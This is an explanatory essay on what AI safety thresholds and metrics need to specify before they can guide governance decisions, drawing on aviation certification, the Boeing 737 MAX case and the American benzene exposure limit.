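# What a Safety Threshold or Performance Metric Must Specify to Guide Governance Decisions

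## What a metric must state before it can support a decision

A safety threshold is a value or description, chosen in advance, at which a regulator or company has to change what it does. A long-standing aviation threshold allows failures that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely no more than once in a billion flight hours. Nuclear regulators limit the yearly chance that a power plant kills a member of the public. The practice is newer in artificial intelligence. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out the levels at which severe risks from their frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models) would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. In early 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) still found no single set of thresholds that everyone accepts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop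 report from September, describes existing thresholds as largely qualitative or as statements about what a model can do.

A metric is a defined quantity together with the procedure for measuring it. A threshold is a value or description, set before the result comes in, that is meant to change what people do when it is crossed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that established risk management follows the same order, with an organization setting its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyzes the risk. A target is a value that an organization tries to reach, and missing it need not oblige anyone to act. A decision rule links a measured result to an action, for example "if the model scores above 75%, the company does not release it without extra safeguards". A company can publish a metric, and even a threshold,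 without writing down a decision rule.

Suppose a company gives a new AI model 100 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work with viruses, and the model answers 70 correctly. The company cannot tell from that score alone whether the model is safe to release. It also needs to know how people perform on the same questions. Practicing virologists might average 40, or 95. If a student with a search engine would score 72, the model adds little. The score may also overstate what the model can do. With four options per question, a model that had the right answer to 60 questions and guessed blindly at the other 40 would score 70 on average. With only 100 questions, the score is also imprecise. If the questions are a random draw from all those the company could have asked, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), about 4.6 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 61%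 to 79%. A threshold of 75% lies inside that interval, so the company still cannot tell whether the model is above or below it.

### Five requirements and a measurement rule

First, the company lacks a rationale, meaning a stated reason for using this metric and this value, based on the harm the threshold is meant to prevent. Without one, the number is arbitrary, and nobody can say later whether it should go up or down. Arbitrary numbers are fairly common in older industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) identifies three ways regulators in other industries have set their limits. Some infer acceptable risk from the risks people accept in ordinary life, such as driving. A few weigh costs against benefits. Most appear to have copied a figure from another industry or country. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly likelihood that regulators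 accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and jurisdiction. This 100,000-fold range does not prove any single figure wrong, since a tunnel and a chemical tanker bring different benefits, but a regulator who copies a figure also copies someone else's judgment about benefits. Maritime regulators, for instance, adopted a ratio of risk to benefit from aviation that used company revenue as a proxy for the benefit to society. Koessler and her co-authors doubt that this would work for AI, because fundamental scientific advances may never show up in revenue.

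A rationale also has to specify which harms the number covers. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three dangers (falling debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total allowed risk rose slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, but someone who saw only the figures 30 and 100 would conclude that the rule had become three times as lax.

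The baseline is whatever the measured value is compared with, such as human performance, existing tools, or the risk already present. Without a stated baseline, the comparison is meaningless. Percentages are especially misleading. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so they want the added risk stated in absolute terms. It is harder to decide what the risk is added to, and AI companies have chosen differently. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) is a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI then belonged. It reports that Anthropic made its initial assessments against the world of 2023, while Meta and Microsoft compared a new model with whatever was already available, including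 other companies' AI models.

Fixed and moving baselines both have drawbacks. A baseline fixed in one year doesn't reflect changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI, and it puts a careful company at a disadvantage when rivals release similar models with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline permits what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If each new model may add up to one percentage point to some yearly risk, and each company measures from the risk level after the previous release, ten releases can add ten points without any of them crossing the threshold. Koessler and colleagues point out a worse version, in which companies count the models they expect from competitors as part of the baseline, so each can behave recklessly on the ground that the others will.

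A metric must also state the burden of compliance, meaning what the regulated party must do to satisfy the threshold. This includes the burden of proof, which covers who has to show that a threshold is or is not crossed and how strong the evidence must be. In the earlier example, the model scored 70%, with an interval from 61% to 79%, against a threshold of 75%. If the company must show with 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold, the company fails. If a regulator must show with the same confidence that the model is above it, the regulator fails. Because the same data can lead to opposite outcomes, a rule that leaves out the burden of proof invites a dispute that could delay a product waiting for release.

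*Affirmative safety* (2024) argues that developers should bear the burden of proving safety, as the makers of nuclear plants and other dangerous technology do. Regulators would name categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, and developers would have to show that their risks stay below those levels. The paper's illustrative levels include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The table listing them omits the period each level covers, although 1 in 100,000 per year is a very different requirement from 1 in 100,000 per model.

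A safety case is one way to put this burden into practice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for its intended setting. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer must argue otherwise. In the paper's sketch for an AI model, the developer first states the scope: who will have access, with what safeguards, and how much the system can later improve before someone must write a new case. The developer then states an objective, such as keeping the yearly probability that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million. The developer might argue that the system is not capable enough to cause such an event even if it attempted to, using evidence from tests, expert opinion and reports from outsiders who tried to provoke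 dangerous behavior. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks the case before it goes to the decision-maker.

In a safety case, the developer must explain why staying below its own thresholds keeps risk acceptable, rather than only report that the model stayed below them. Critics reply that safety cases create false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and just as hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, but say that most practitioners believe in them. The criticism applies particularly to AI, because the developer usually knows far more about the system than any reviewer and also selects the evidence.

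Compliance also takes money, time and effort, and British safety law has a developed way of weighing these against the benefit. Nuclear regulators in the United Kingdom treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between such limits, operators in many industries must bring risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means they must keep reducing it until theburden of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Critics find the phrase vague, but an operator can at least tell from it when that burden is a valid argument against reducing risk further. Regulators carry a burden too, since they need expertise to check a company's risk estimates and must do so case by case.

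Decision authority belongs to whoever may set the threshold, judge whether a result crosses it, grant exceptions, or change it. If nobody outside the company holds any of these powers, the judgment is self-interested. A company with a finished product has a strong incentive to decide, after seeing the risk estimate, that the estimate is acceptable. Setting the threshold beforehand prevents this, but Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that it also strengthens the incentive to produce a low estimate. They consider regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable.

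A safety framework can set up committees and decision procedures without naming who is responsible for each risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the framework of G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, at 90% for having a management-level risk committee and 75% for its go/no-go decision procedure, but 0% for naming a person who owns each risk. A rule should also name who may change a threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes audits for companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the best, recommends that any law containing such a cutoff allow for later change, because the field moves quickly. That is sensible, but whoever has the power to change a threshold may also remove it when it becomes inconvenient.

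The consequence is the action that follows when a threshold is crossed or a requirement is not met. If the rule names no consequence, probably nobody will act on the result. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that without thresholds set beforehand, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc. The consequence can be a ban, a duty to notify the board of directors, further tests with outside evaluators, or a pause until a regulator gives permission. Many AI companies respond to a dangerous capability with closer assessment and stronger safeguards, then decide separately whether the model can be released with those safeguards in place. Yet the brief lists as an open question how developers should determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

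A metric needs a measurement rule that fixes the test conditions, the scoring and the treatment of uncertainty, so that two measurements are comparable. None of the five requirements can be applied without one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of what an AI company should report about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, the number of questions and how they were scored, the version of the model tested, which safeguards were active, how the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, the number of runs, and who was in the human comparison group. Many published reports omit such details, even though they affect whether scores can be compared. For example, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into open-ended questions for one of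 its models. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test, but a score of 70% on one version is not comparable with 70% on the other.

A loose measurement rule also makes gaming easier. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars, and McCaslin and her co-authors cite the case as a warning to the AI industry. The general problem is known as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A test score tracks danger fairly well as long as nobody has a reason to change the score without changing the danger. Once permission to sell depends on the score, the easiest way to lower it may not reduce the danger. The company in the invented example could pick easier reference questions for its human comparison group, test an early version, make little effort to draw out the model's ability, or train the model to refuse anything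 that resembles the test. A measurement rule can forbid each of these tactics, but not tactics that nobody has thought of yet.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Thresholds for AI differ in how directly they measure harm. A risk threshold is a probability and severity of harm, such as a yearly chance of an event with a given number of deaths. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving a novice workable instructions for a weapon, and usually comes with required safeguards. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. European law uses 10^25, and an American order, since rescinded, used 10^26.

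People measure compute and capabilities as proxies for harm because they are easier to observe. Training compute is simple to count, and a company can forecast it before training ends, but it is a poor guide to harm because a small, efficient model may be dangerous and a large one benign. Capabilities are closer to harm, and testers can examine them directly, but they leave out how many people want to misuse a model, how competent those people are, and how well society has prepared. Risk estimates include all of these factors, which makes them unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which hold intelligence about attackers.

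Koessler and colleagues propose using compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve scrutiny. Risk thresholds would provide the principled basis for setting capability thresholds, and actual decisions would rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The procedure starts with a limit on some harm. Analysts then build a risk model, which describes the steps that lead from an AI model's capability to that harm. For a biological attack, these might be the idea, the acquisition of material, production and release. Finally, they look for the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit, and for the safeguards that would bring it back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company can then test for the capability instead of estimating the risk again at every release.

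An example with invented figures shows how a capability threshold can be derived from a risk threshold, and how much the result depends on the estimated number of attackers. Suppose two groups a year attempt an attack, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.002 a year. If the risk threshold allows AI to add 0.001 a year, the capability threshold belongs at the point where a model would raise each group's chance to 1.5 in 1,000. If there are really four such groups, the permitted increase in each group's chance falls by half, from 0.5 to 0.25 in 1,000, and the capability threshold should have been much stricter, even though the AI model is the same.

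The weak point of the proposal is that an unreliable risk estimate remains unreliable even if analysts use it only once, at the start, to set a capability threshold. Koessler and her co-authors recognize this, so until the estimates improve, they want risk thresholds to "inform" decisions rather than determine them, alongside expert judgment and ordinary principles of safe design. They still think the estimates are worth making because companies were already setting capability thresholds by asking whether a capability could lead to disaster, mostly without asking how likely that was. A rough estimate at least makes the assumed number of attackers explicit, so that someone with better information can correct it.

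### What experts agree on

The most systematic evidence of expert opinion comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In September and October 2024, the researchers invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. Participants agreed most strongly that external actors should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56), followed by statements that thresholds should be enforceable (1.46) and justified (1.42). They disagreed that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43), disagreed mildly that governments alone should do so (−0.42), and preferred panels of many interested parties (1.08).

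Respondents agreed that a threshold needs a justification, but not on what the justification should be. For risk thresholds, expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) received similar, lukewarm support. The proposal to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds averaged 0.54, but respondents from private companies averaged −0.08 and everyone else 0.70. Jonas Schuett, who led the survey, also co-authored that proposal, so finding weak support for it did not serve his interests.

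Schuett and colleagues report agreement that companies should disclose a threshold breach and inform the main parties concerned, but no agreement on what else should follow. Their own figures show slightly more agreement than that. Public disclosure averaged 0.81, while closer scrutiny after a model exceeds a risk threshold averaged 1.49, and extra safeguards after it exceeds a capability threshold averaged 1.23. Participants did not agree overall that exceeding a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as no release (0.00). They did agree that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities (1.13). Until that is clear, a requirement to add safeguards gives companies little guidance.

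These averages need careful interpretation. The invitations went to 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 researchers outside it, who were not a random sample. Every question was optional, so only 112 to 114 people rated the statements in the last one. An average of zero could mean that participants were indifferent or that they were split between opposing views. Some of the wording was also ambiguous. Participants strongly favored "future-proof" thresholds, but the phrase can mean thresholds that survive technical change or thresholds that regulators update often, which are nearly opposite requirements. The answers are also two years old, and the field changes quickly.

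The survey never asked whether thresholds suit AI at all, and its report acknowledges that this omission may have suggested that they do. Some participants raised the doubt anyway. Aviation has a record of well-understood failures from which to estimate the risk of future ones, while a general-purpose model has countless uses and few recorded disasters. Others objected that the questions assumed danger grows with capability and concentrated on single models, when harm may come from larger systems or from several AI systems interacting. One respondent to a public consultation held alongside the survey said of risk thresholds that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability".

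Koessler and colleagues' partial answer is that a company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the level down, so refusing to set a threshold only hides that choice. A regulator could deal with the uncountable uses by specifying which harms count, much as courts already limit liability to some of the consequences of an act. This is a good argument for making companies state what risk they are willing to accept, but a weaker one for making them state it as a number. The experts seem to have recognized this difference, since the statement that thresholds should be quantitative or at least semi-quantitative drew the most neutral answers (32.2%) of all 98 statements.

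## Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new type of airliner before an airline can fly it in the United States. One of the rules the manufacturer must meet, Section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, covers systems such as hydraulics, electrical power and flight controls, and requires any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, whatever combination of broken parts produces it. In an advisory circular on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA quantifies "extremely improbable" as an average probability of about 10^-9, or one in a billion, per hour of flight.

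### Where the number comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British regulator estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that roughly a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. It concluded that the systems of a new aircraft should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours. That target applied to all the systems together, so nobody could tell whether an aircraft met it without analyzing every hazard and adding up the results. The regulator found this impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and gave each an equal share of the target:

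10^-6 × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

The FAA adopted this approach in 1982, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the same figure. In the guidance published with *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, EASA repeats the derivation and concedes that the number of failure conditions is an arbitrary assumption.

This rationale is crude but easy to check. Anyone who disagrees with one of the factors can change it and recalculate the limit. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would exceed the overall target threefold. The baseline is also explicit. It is the accident record of the time, on the reasoning that new aircraft should be no worse than old ones.

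That record has since improved. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international panel of regulators, put the worldwide average over five years at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. The rate per hour is lower still, because most flights last longer than an hour. Repeating the British calculation with recent data would probably give a stricter limit. The FAA has kept the old one because it considers airliners' safety in service acceptable.

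The limit is less strict than it sounds when a fleet is large. Suppose 1,000 airliners of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, for a total of 90 million flight hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average over the fleet's life. That fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody expects the condition to happen to any aircraft of that type. But a hundred such conditions would cause nine catastrophes on average. The FAA stresses that its numbers are not goals for the accident rate, and it attributes the actual safety record to these numbers combined with cautious design.

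### Severity classes

The limits are looser for less severe failures. The FAA and EASA sort failure conditions into five classes, and the mildest, "no safety effect", has no limit.

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, discomfort for passengers | About 10^-3 or less (no calculation required) |
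| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the pilots | About 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10^-9 or less |

Each step up in severity divides the allowed probability by 100, so misclassifying a failure condition matters much more than miscalculating its probability. A manufacturer that wrongly classifies a catastrophic failure condition as major gets a limit 10,000 times looser. By comparison, the FAA tolerates a calculated probability up to three times the limit in the two most severe classes, because data on how often parts fail are imprecise.

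### How a manufacturer shows compliance

Test flights cannot establish a probability of 10^-9, because 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without the failure. Manufacturers instead analyze the design, starting with a functional hazard assessment. They list what each system does, consider what would happen if it stopped or malfunctioned, and assign a severity class to the result. This step relies on engineering judgment, and the FAA calls it "necessarily qualitative".

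For a complex system whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the manufacturer normally also has to estimate probabilities. A common tool is the fault tree. The analyst puts the failure condition at the top and works down to the individual failures that could produce it. The analyst adds the probabilities of two rare failures if either alone would produce the condition, and multiplies them if both are needed and the failures are independent.

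Suppose pilots lose control only if two computers fail in the same hour, and each computer fails once in 100,000 hours. The probability is 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10 per hour, a tenth of the limit. Now suppose that 1% of each computer's failures come from a shared power supply. The power supply alone would then disable both computers at a rate of 10^-5 × 0.01 = 10^-7 per hour, 100 times the limit.

Because hidden links like this are easy to miss, the FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. Failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent count as one, so the shared power supply would rule out the design in the example. The FAA allows a few narrow exceptions, such as a failure that any experienced person would agree simply would not occur, but manufacturers cannot use a probability calculation to justify an exception.

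Failures can also go unnoticed, and a backup that broke months ago offers no protection. If a catastrophe requires one hidden failure and one further failure, the FAA generally wants at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the hidden failure is already present. The further failure may then occur at a rate of up to about 10^-6 per hour, because 10^-3 × 10^-6 = 10^-9. The manufacturer must first show that adding more protection would be impractical.

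Some important inputs are not assigned a probability. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify pilots' errors, so if pilots can recognize a failure and deal with it without exceptional skill, exceptional strength or an excessive workload, the manufacturer may assume that they will. Engineers cannot test complex software in every possible state, so manufacturers follow a documented development process, which must be more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm. For escape slides and emergency lighting, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead of applying the probability limits, because evacuations vary too much to calculate the odds.

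The manufacturer bears the burden of proof, and the FAA decides whether the evidence is sufficient. A calculation that meets the 10^-9 limit is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. If the manufacturer cannot show compliance, the FAA does not issue a type certificate (its approval of the design), and the manufacturer cannot deliver the aircraft to airlines. The FAA does not check every part of an application itself. Under organization designation authorization, it lets selected employees of the manufacturer approve parts of the design on its behalf.

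### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017 as a new version of a design it had approved in 1967. The changes included new engines and a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and later modified it for low speeds. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, wrote that MCAS had evolved from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

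A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed shortly after takeoff from Jakarta in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the type in the United States three days after the second crash. Its own review of the aircraft identified several safety issues with MCAS: it relied on a single sensor, could reset and repeat its command, and could move the stabilizer too far.

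In the guidance in force at the time, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the FAA told manufacturers to assume that any single component could fail, however unlikely, and to ensure that the aircraft could still fly on and land safely. According to a September 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, Boeing had classified the severity of an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, expecting pilots to recognize the movement and counteract it. On Boeing's assessment the result would not be catastrophic, so the ban on single failures that cause a catastrophe did not rule out a design with a single critical sensor.

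Boeing had tested the assumption about pilots, but the Safety Board found that the company's simulator tests moved the stabilizer without reproducing the false sensor reading, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that the same fault would set off. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. One of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing did not share this with the FAA.

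An invented example shows how much depended on the pilots. If a sensor fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and every crew responds correctly, it causes no crashes. If one crew in a hundred fails to respond in time, the crash rate is 10^-5 × 0.01 = 10^-7 per hour, which is 100 times the limit for catastrophic failures. The method has no way to include the one-in-a-hundred figure, because it either allows a manufacturer to count on the pilots or does not.

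The Joint Authorities Technical Review examined how the FAA came to accept all this. Its 28 members, besides Hart, came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. They found the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognize and react to failures was out of date. Hart also questioned whether certification adequately considered startled pilots facing several alarms at once.

The FAA had left much of the judgment to Boeing. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS, because it knew too little about the function and had only "limited involvement". The panel also reported "undue pressures" on the Boeing employees exercising the FAA's authority. It found that the FAA had sometimes broken its own rules and had lacked the resources and expertise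 to vet the design changes fully (Insurance Journal, *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., 'Undue Pressure' from Boeing for 737 Max*, 2019). Better-staffed reviewers might still have missed the problem, since the panel found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function" (Shepardson and Freed, *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, 2019).

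A separate rule for modified aircraft made this easier. It requires a manufacturer to reassess only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect, and it allows some older safety requirements to keep applying to the rest. The panel found that the FAA and Boeing had followed this process, and that it worked for individual changes but not for their cumulative effect, so following the rule more strictly would not have helped. Hart concluded more generally that as systems become more complex, complying with every applicable regulation does not necessarily make an aircraft safe.

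The panel worked for only about five months, and its members made recommendations individually, without needing the others to agree. But the FAA had commissioned the review and supplied some of the members, so the criticism of the FAA is hard to dismiss as hostile. Boeing's classification meant that an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight never had to meet the 10^-9 limit, so these findings don't imply that the limit was wrong.

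### Rule changes since the crashes

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 prohibits the FAA from delegating a finding about a critical new design feature until the agency itself has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human behavior. Congress also instructed the FAA to emphasize clear documentation of failure modes and of the time pilots need to respond to them, which the agency did in the 2024 circular.

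In August 2024, the FAA amended section 25.1309 to write the ban on catastrophic single failures into the regulation, add the hazardous class that Europe already had, and set explicit limits on hidden failures. Under the new circular, manufacturers that rely on pilots to respond to a failure should verify that the alert will appear, that pilots will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. Manufacturers should also consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all. These changes address the inputs to the analysis and leave the limit at 10^-9.

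Modified aircraft are still a weak point. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review wanted the FAA to evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft. The 2024 circular leaves modifications to a case-by-case decision, and for some, the manufacturer only has to state that its existing safety assessment still applies. The FAA has also begun to delegate more again. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some individual 737 MAX aircraft, a power the FAA had withdrawn in 2019. These certificates confirm that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, which is a narrower judgment than the one that went wrong with MCAS.

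### Whether AI could have a similar limit

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought people from the nuclear and aviation industries together with AI companies and researchers to discuss thresholds. According to the OECD, participants raised the same doubts about probabilistic limits for AI as some respondents to the expert survey, namely that frontier systems are too new and too general-purpose for reliable risk estimates. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

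That reply deals with novelty but not with generality, since a reactor has one purpose and a known list of parts. The British regulators behind the 10^-9 figure also knew the rate of past accidents and had a rough idea of what share came from aircraft systems. An AI regulator has neither for the disasters that worry people most. The only input to the derivation it could easily supply is the arbitrary assumption of a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Fault trees would also be difficult to use. An analyst can multiply the failure probabilities of a pump and its backup if the two fail independently, but a person who wants a model's help with a weapon may keep trying until both of its safeguards fail.

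Koessler and colleagues want companies to use risk estimates mainly to set capability thresholds. As a precedent for this indirect use, they cite American nuclear regulators, who use risk thresholds to determine which safety measures are adequate. An AI regulator that did the same could revise the required measures as risk estimates improved.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", meaning the replacement of established methods with vague ones that keep the same names. Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned about general-purpose models in military systems and critical infrastructure, where engineers already work to numerical limits. At the most demanding of four common "safety integrity levels", for example, a protective function may fail no more than once in every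 10,000 times it is needed. They argue that AI companies instead claim that a model will not cause, say, a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining the catastrophe.

Developers traditionally use a safety case to show that a system meets a limit derived from a separate analysis of how much risk society accepts. Khlaaf and Myers West also object that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the safety case to set that limit. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis during the Cold War and who held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. By that standard, a company that chooses its own limit takes over a decision that belongs to the public.

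Khlaaf and Myers West use aircraft certification as a precedent, since regulators approve a particular design against particular requirements rather than a "generic" vehicle. By the same logic, an AI model's score on general puzzles is poor evidence that it can safely help select military targets. They also reject average human performance as the acceptable level of risk, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do.

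Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is convincing for systems with a defined job. If a company wants to put a language model into a cockpit or a weapon, engineers can list what the system must do and what happens when it fails, and the difficulty of meeting the existing limit is no reason to relax it. The argument is less convincing for a general-purpose chatbot. They themselves say there is no standard way to assess "general" safety, so the developer of such a model has nothing adequate to submit. A regulator who accepted this would have to approve individual uses and prohibit the rest, or settle for weaker evidence. The claim that capability thresholds lower the standard is also weaker where no enforced numerical standard existed before.

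Aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures does not rely on probabilities, so an AI regulator could borrow it without estimating how likely any disaster is. The regulator might require that the failure of any one safeguard, such as a filter on dangerous questions, not be enough to let a user get serious help with a biological weapon. The developer would then have to show that the safeguards fail independently. Two filters trained on the same examples may well miss the same question, in which case they should count as one.

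## The American benzene limit and the duty to justify a number

Benzene is a liquid found in small amounts in gasoline and used to make solvents, detergents and pesticides. It evaporates quickly, and workers who breathe high concentrations for years can develop leukemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets American workplace safety rules, cut the legal limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) because OSHA had not found that the old one left workers at significant risk. In 1987 OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again, this time with a risk estimate, and it is still in force.

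In aviation, the manufacturer has to prove that its design meets the FAA's limit. The benzene dispute was about what a regulator has to prove before it may set a limit.

### Where 1 ppm came from

OSHA adopted the 10 ppm limit in 1971 from a national consensus standard. In 1974 its research arm, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), saw a "distinct possibility" that benzene caused leukemia. But all the known cases involved very high exposures, so NIOSH recommended no change. By 1976 it considered the link proven and recommended a limit of 1 ppm, although nobody had established how the risk varied with the dose.

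Two practical reasons for setting the limit at 1 ppm were sensible but had nothing to do with leukemia. NIOSH had first chosen that figure for vinyl chloride, another industrial chemical, because it was roughly the lowest concentration that fairly simple instruments could detect. A lower limit for benzene might also have forced employers to remove traces already in the outdoor air, which reached 0.5 ppm in some places.

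A study of two Ohio factories seemed to supply a better reason, but OSHA eventually conceded that it could not link the leukemia deaths in the study to any particular exposure. Seven of 748 workers had died of leukemia, compared with an expected 1.4. The first report put exposures at no more than about 15 ppm, based on a 1946 state document that described the air in one factory as within "safe" limits. The researchers later acknowledged that the level considered safe in 1946 was 100 ppm, and a 1948 survey had found well over 100 ppm in the other factory.

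OSHA did not think it needed such a link. Its policy was to assume that a carcinogen has no safe level unless someone demonstrates one, and to set the limit as low as feasible. A limit was feasible if the technology to meet it existed and the cost would not ruin the affected industries. When OSHA proposed the permanent rule in 1977, it asked the public whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

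The final rule, issued in February 1978, required employers to keep benzene at or below 1 ppm averaged over an eight-hour day, and below 5 ppm in any 15-minute period. Above 0.5 ppm, they had to measure the air every three months and offer medical examinations twice a year. But OSHA gave no health-based reason for setting the eight-hour limit at 1 ppm rather than, say, 5 ppm.

### Costs and benefits before the court

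OSHA estimated that employers would have to invest about $266 million in equipment, spend another $187 million to $205 million in the first year on monitoring, medical tests, training and respirators, and then pay about $34 million a year. By its figures, the rule would reduce exposure for only 35,000 workers. The initial cost per worker would be $1,390 in rubber manufacturing, $39,675 in petrochemicals and $82,000 in the refineries that produced benzene. The rule exempted gas stations, which had 795,000 employees with generally very low exposures.

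OSHA said the benefits were likely to be "appreciable" but that it could not calculate them. An industry witness estimated that the lower limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. On that estimate, employers would have spent roughly $630 million in the first six years to prevent at most two deaths, although some of the equipment would have lasted longer.

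The same estimate looks worse for the industry when expressed as a risk per worker. Two deaths in six years among 30,000 people is 1 in 90,000 per worker per year, or 1 in 2,000 over a 45-year working life. Many of these workers breathed much less than 10 ppm, so the risk at the limit would have been higher. OSHA rejected the estimate because it was hard to reconcile with the deaths recorded at higher exposures, and relied instead on its policy for carcinogens. It could have adopted the estimate and argued that even this risk was too high.

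### The significant-risk test

A federal appeals court invalidated the rule in 1978, and the Supreme Court upheld that judgment by five votes to four. No opinion had majority support. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, which two justices joined in full and a third, Lewis Powell, joined for the most part.

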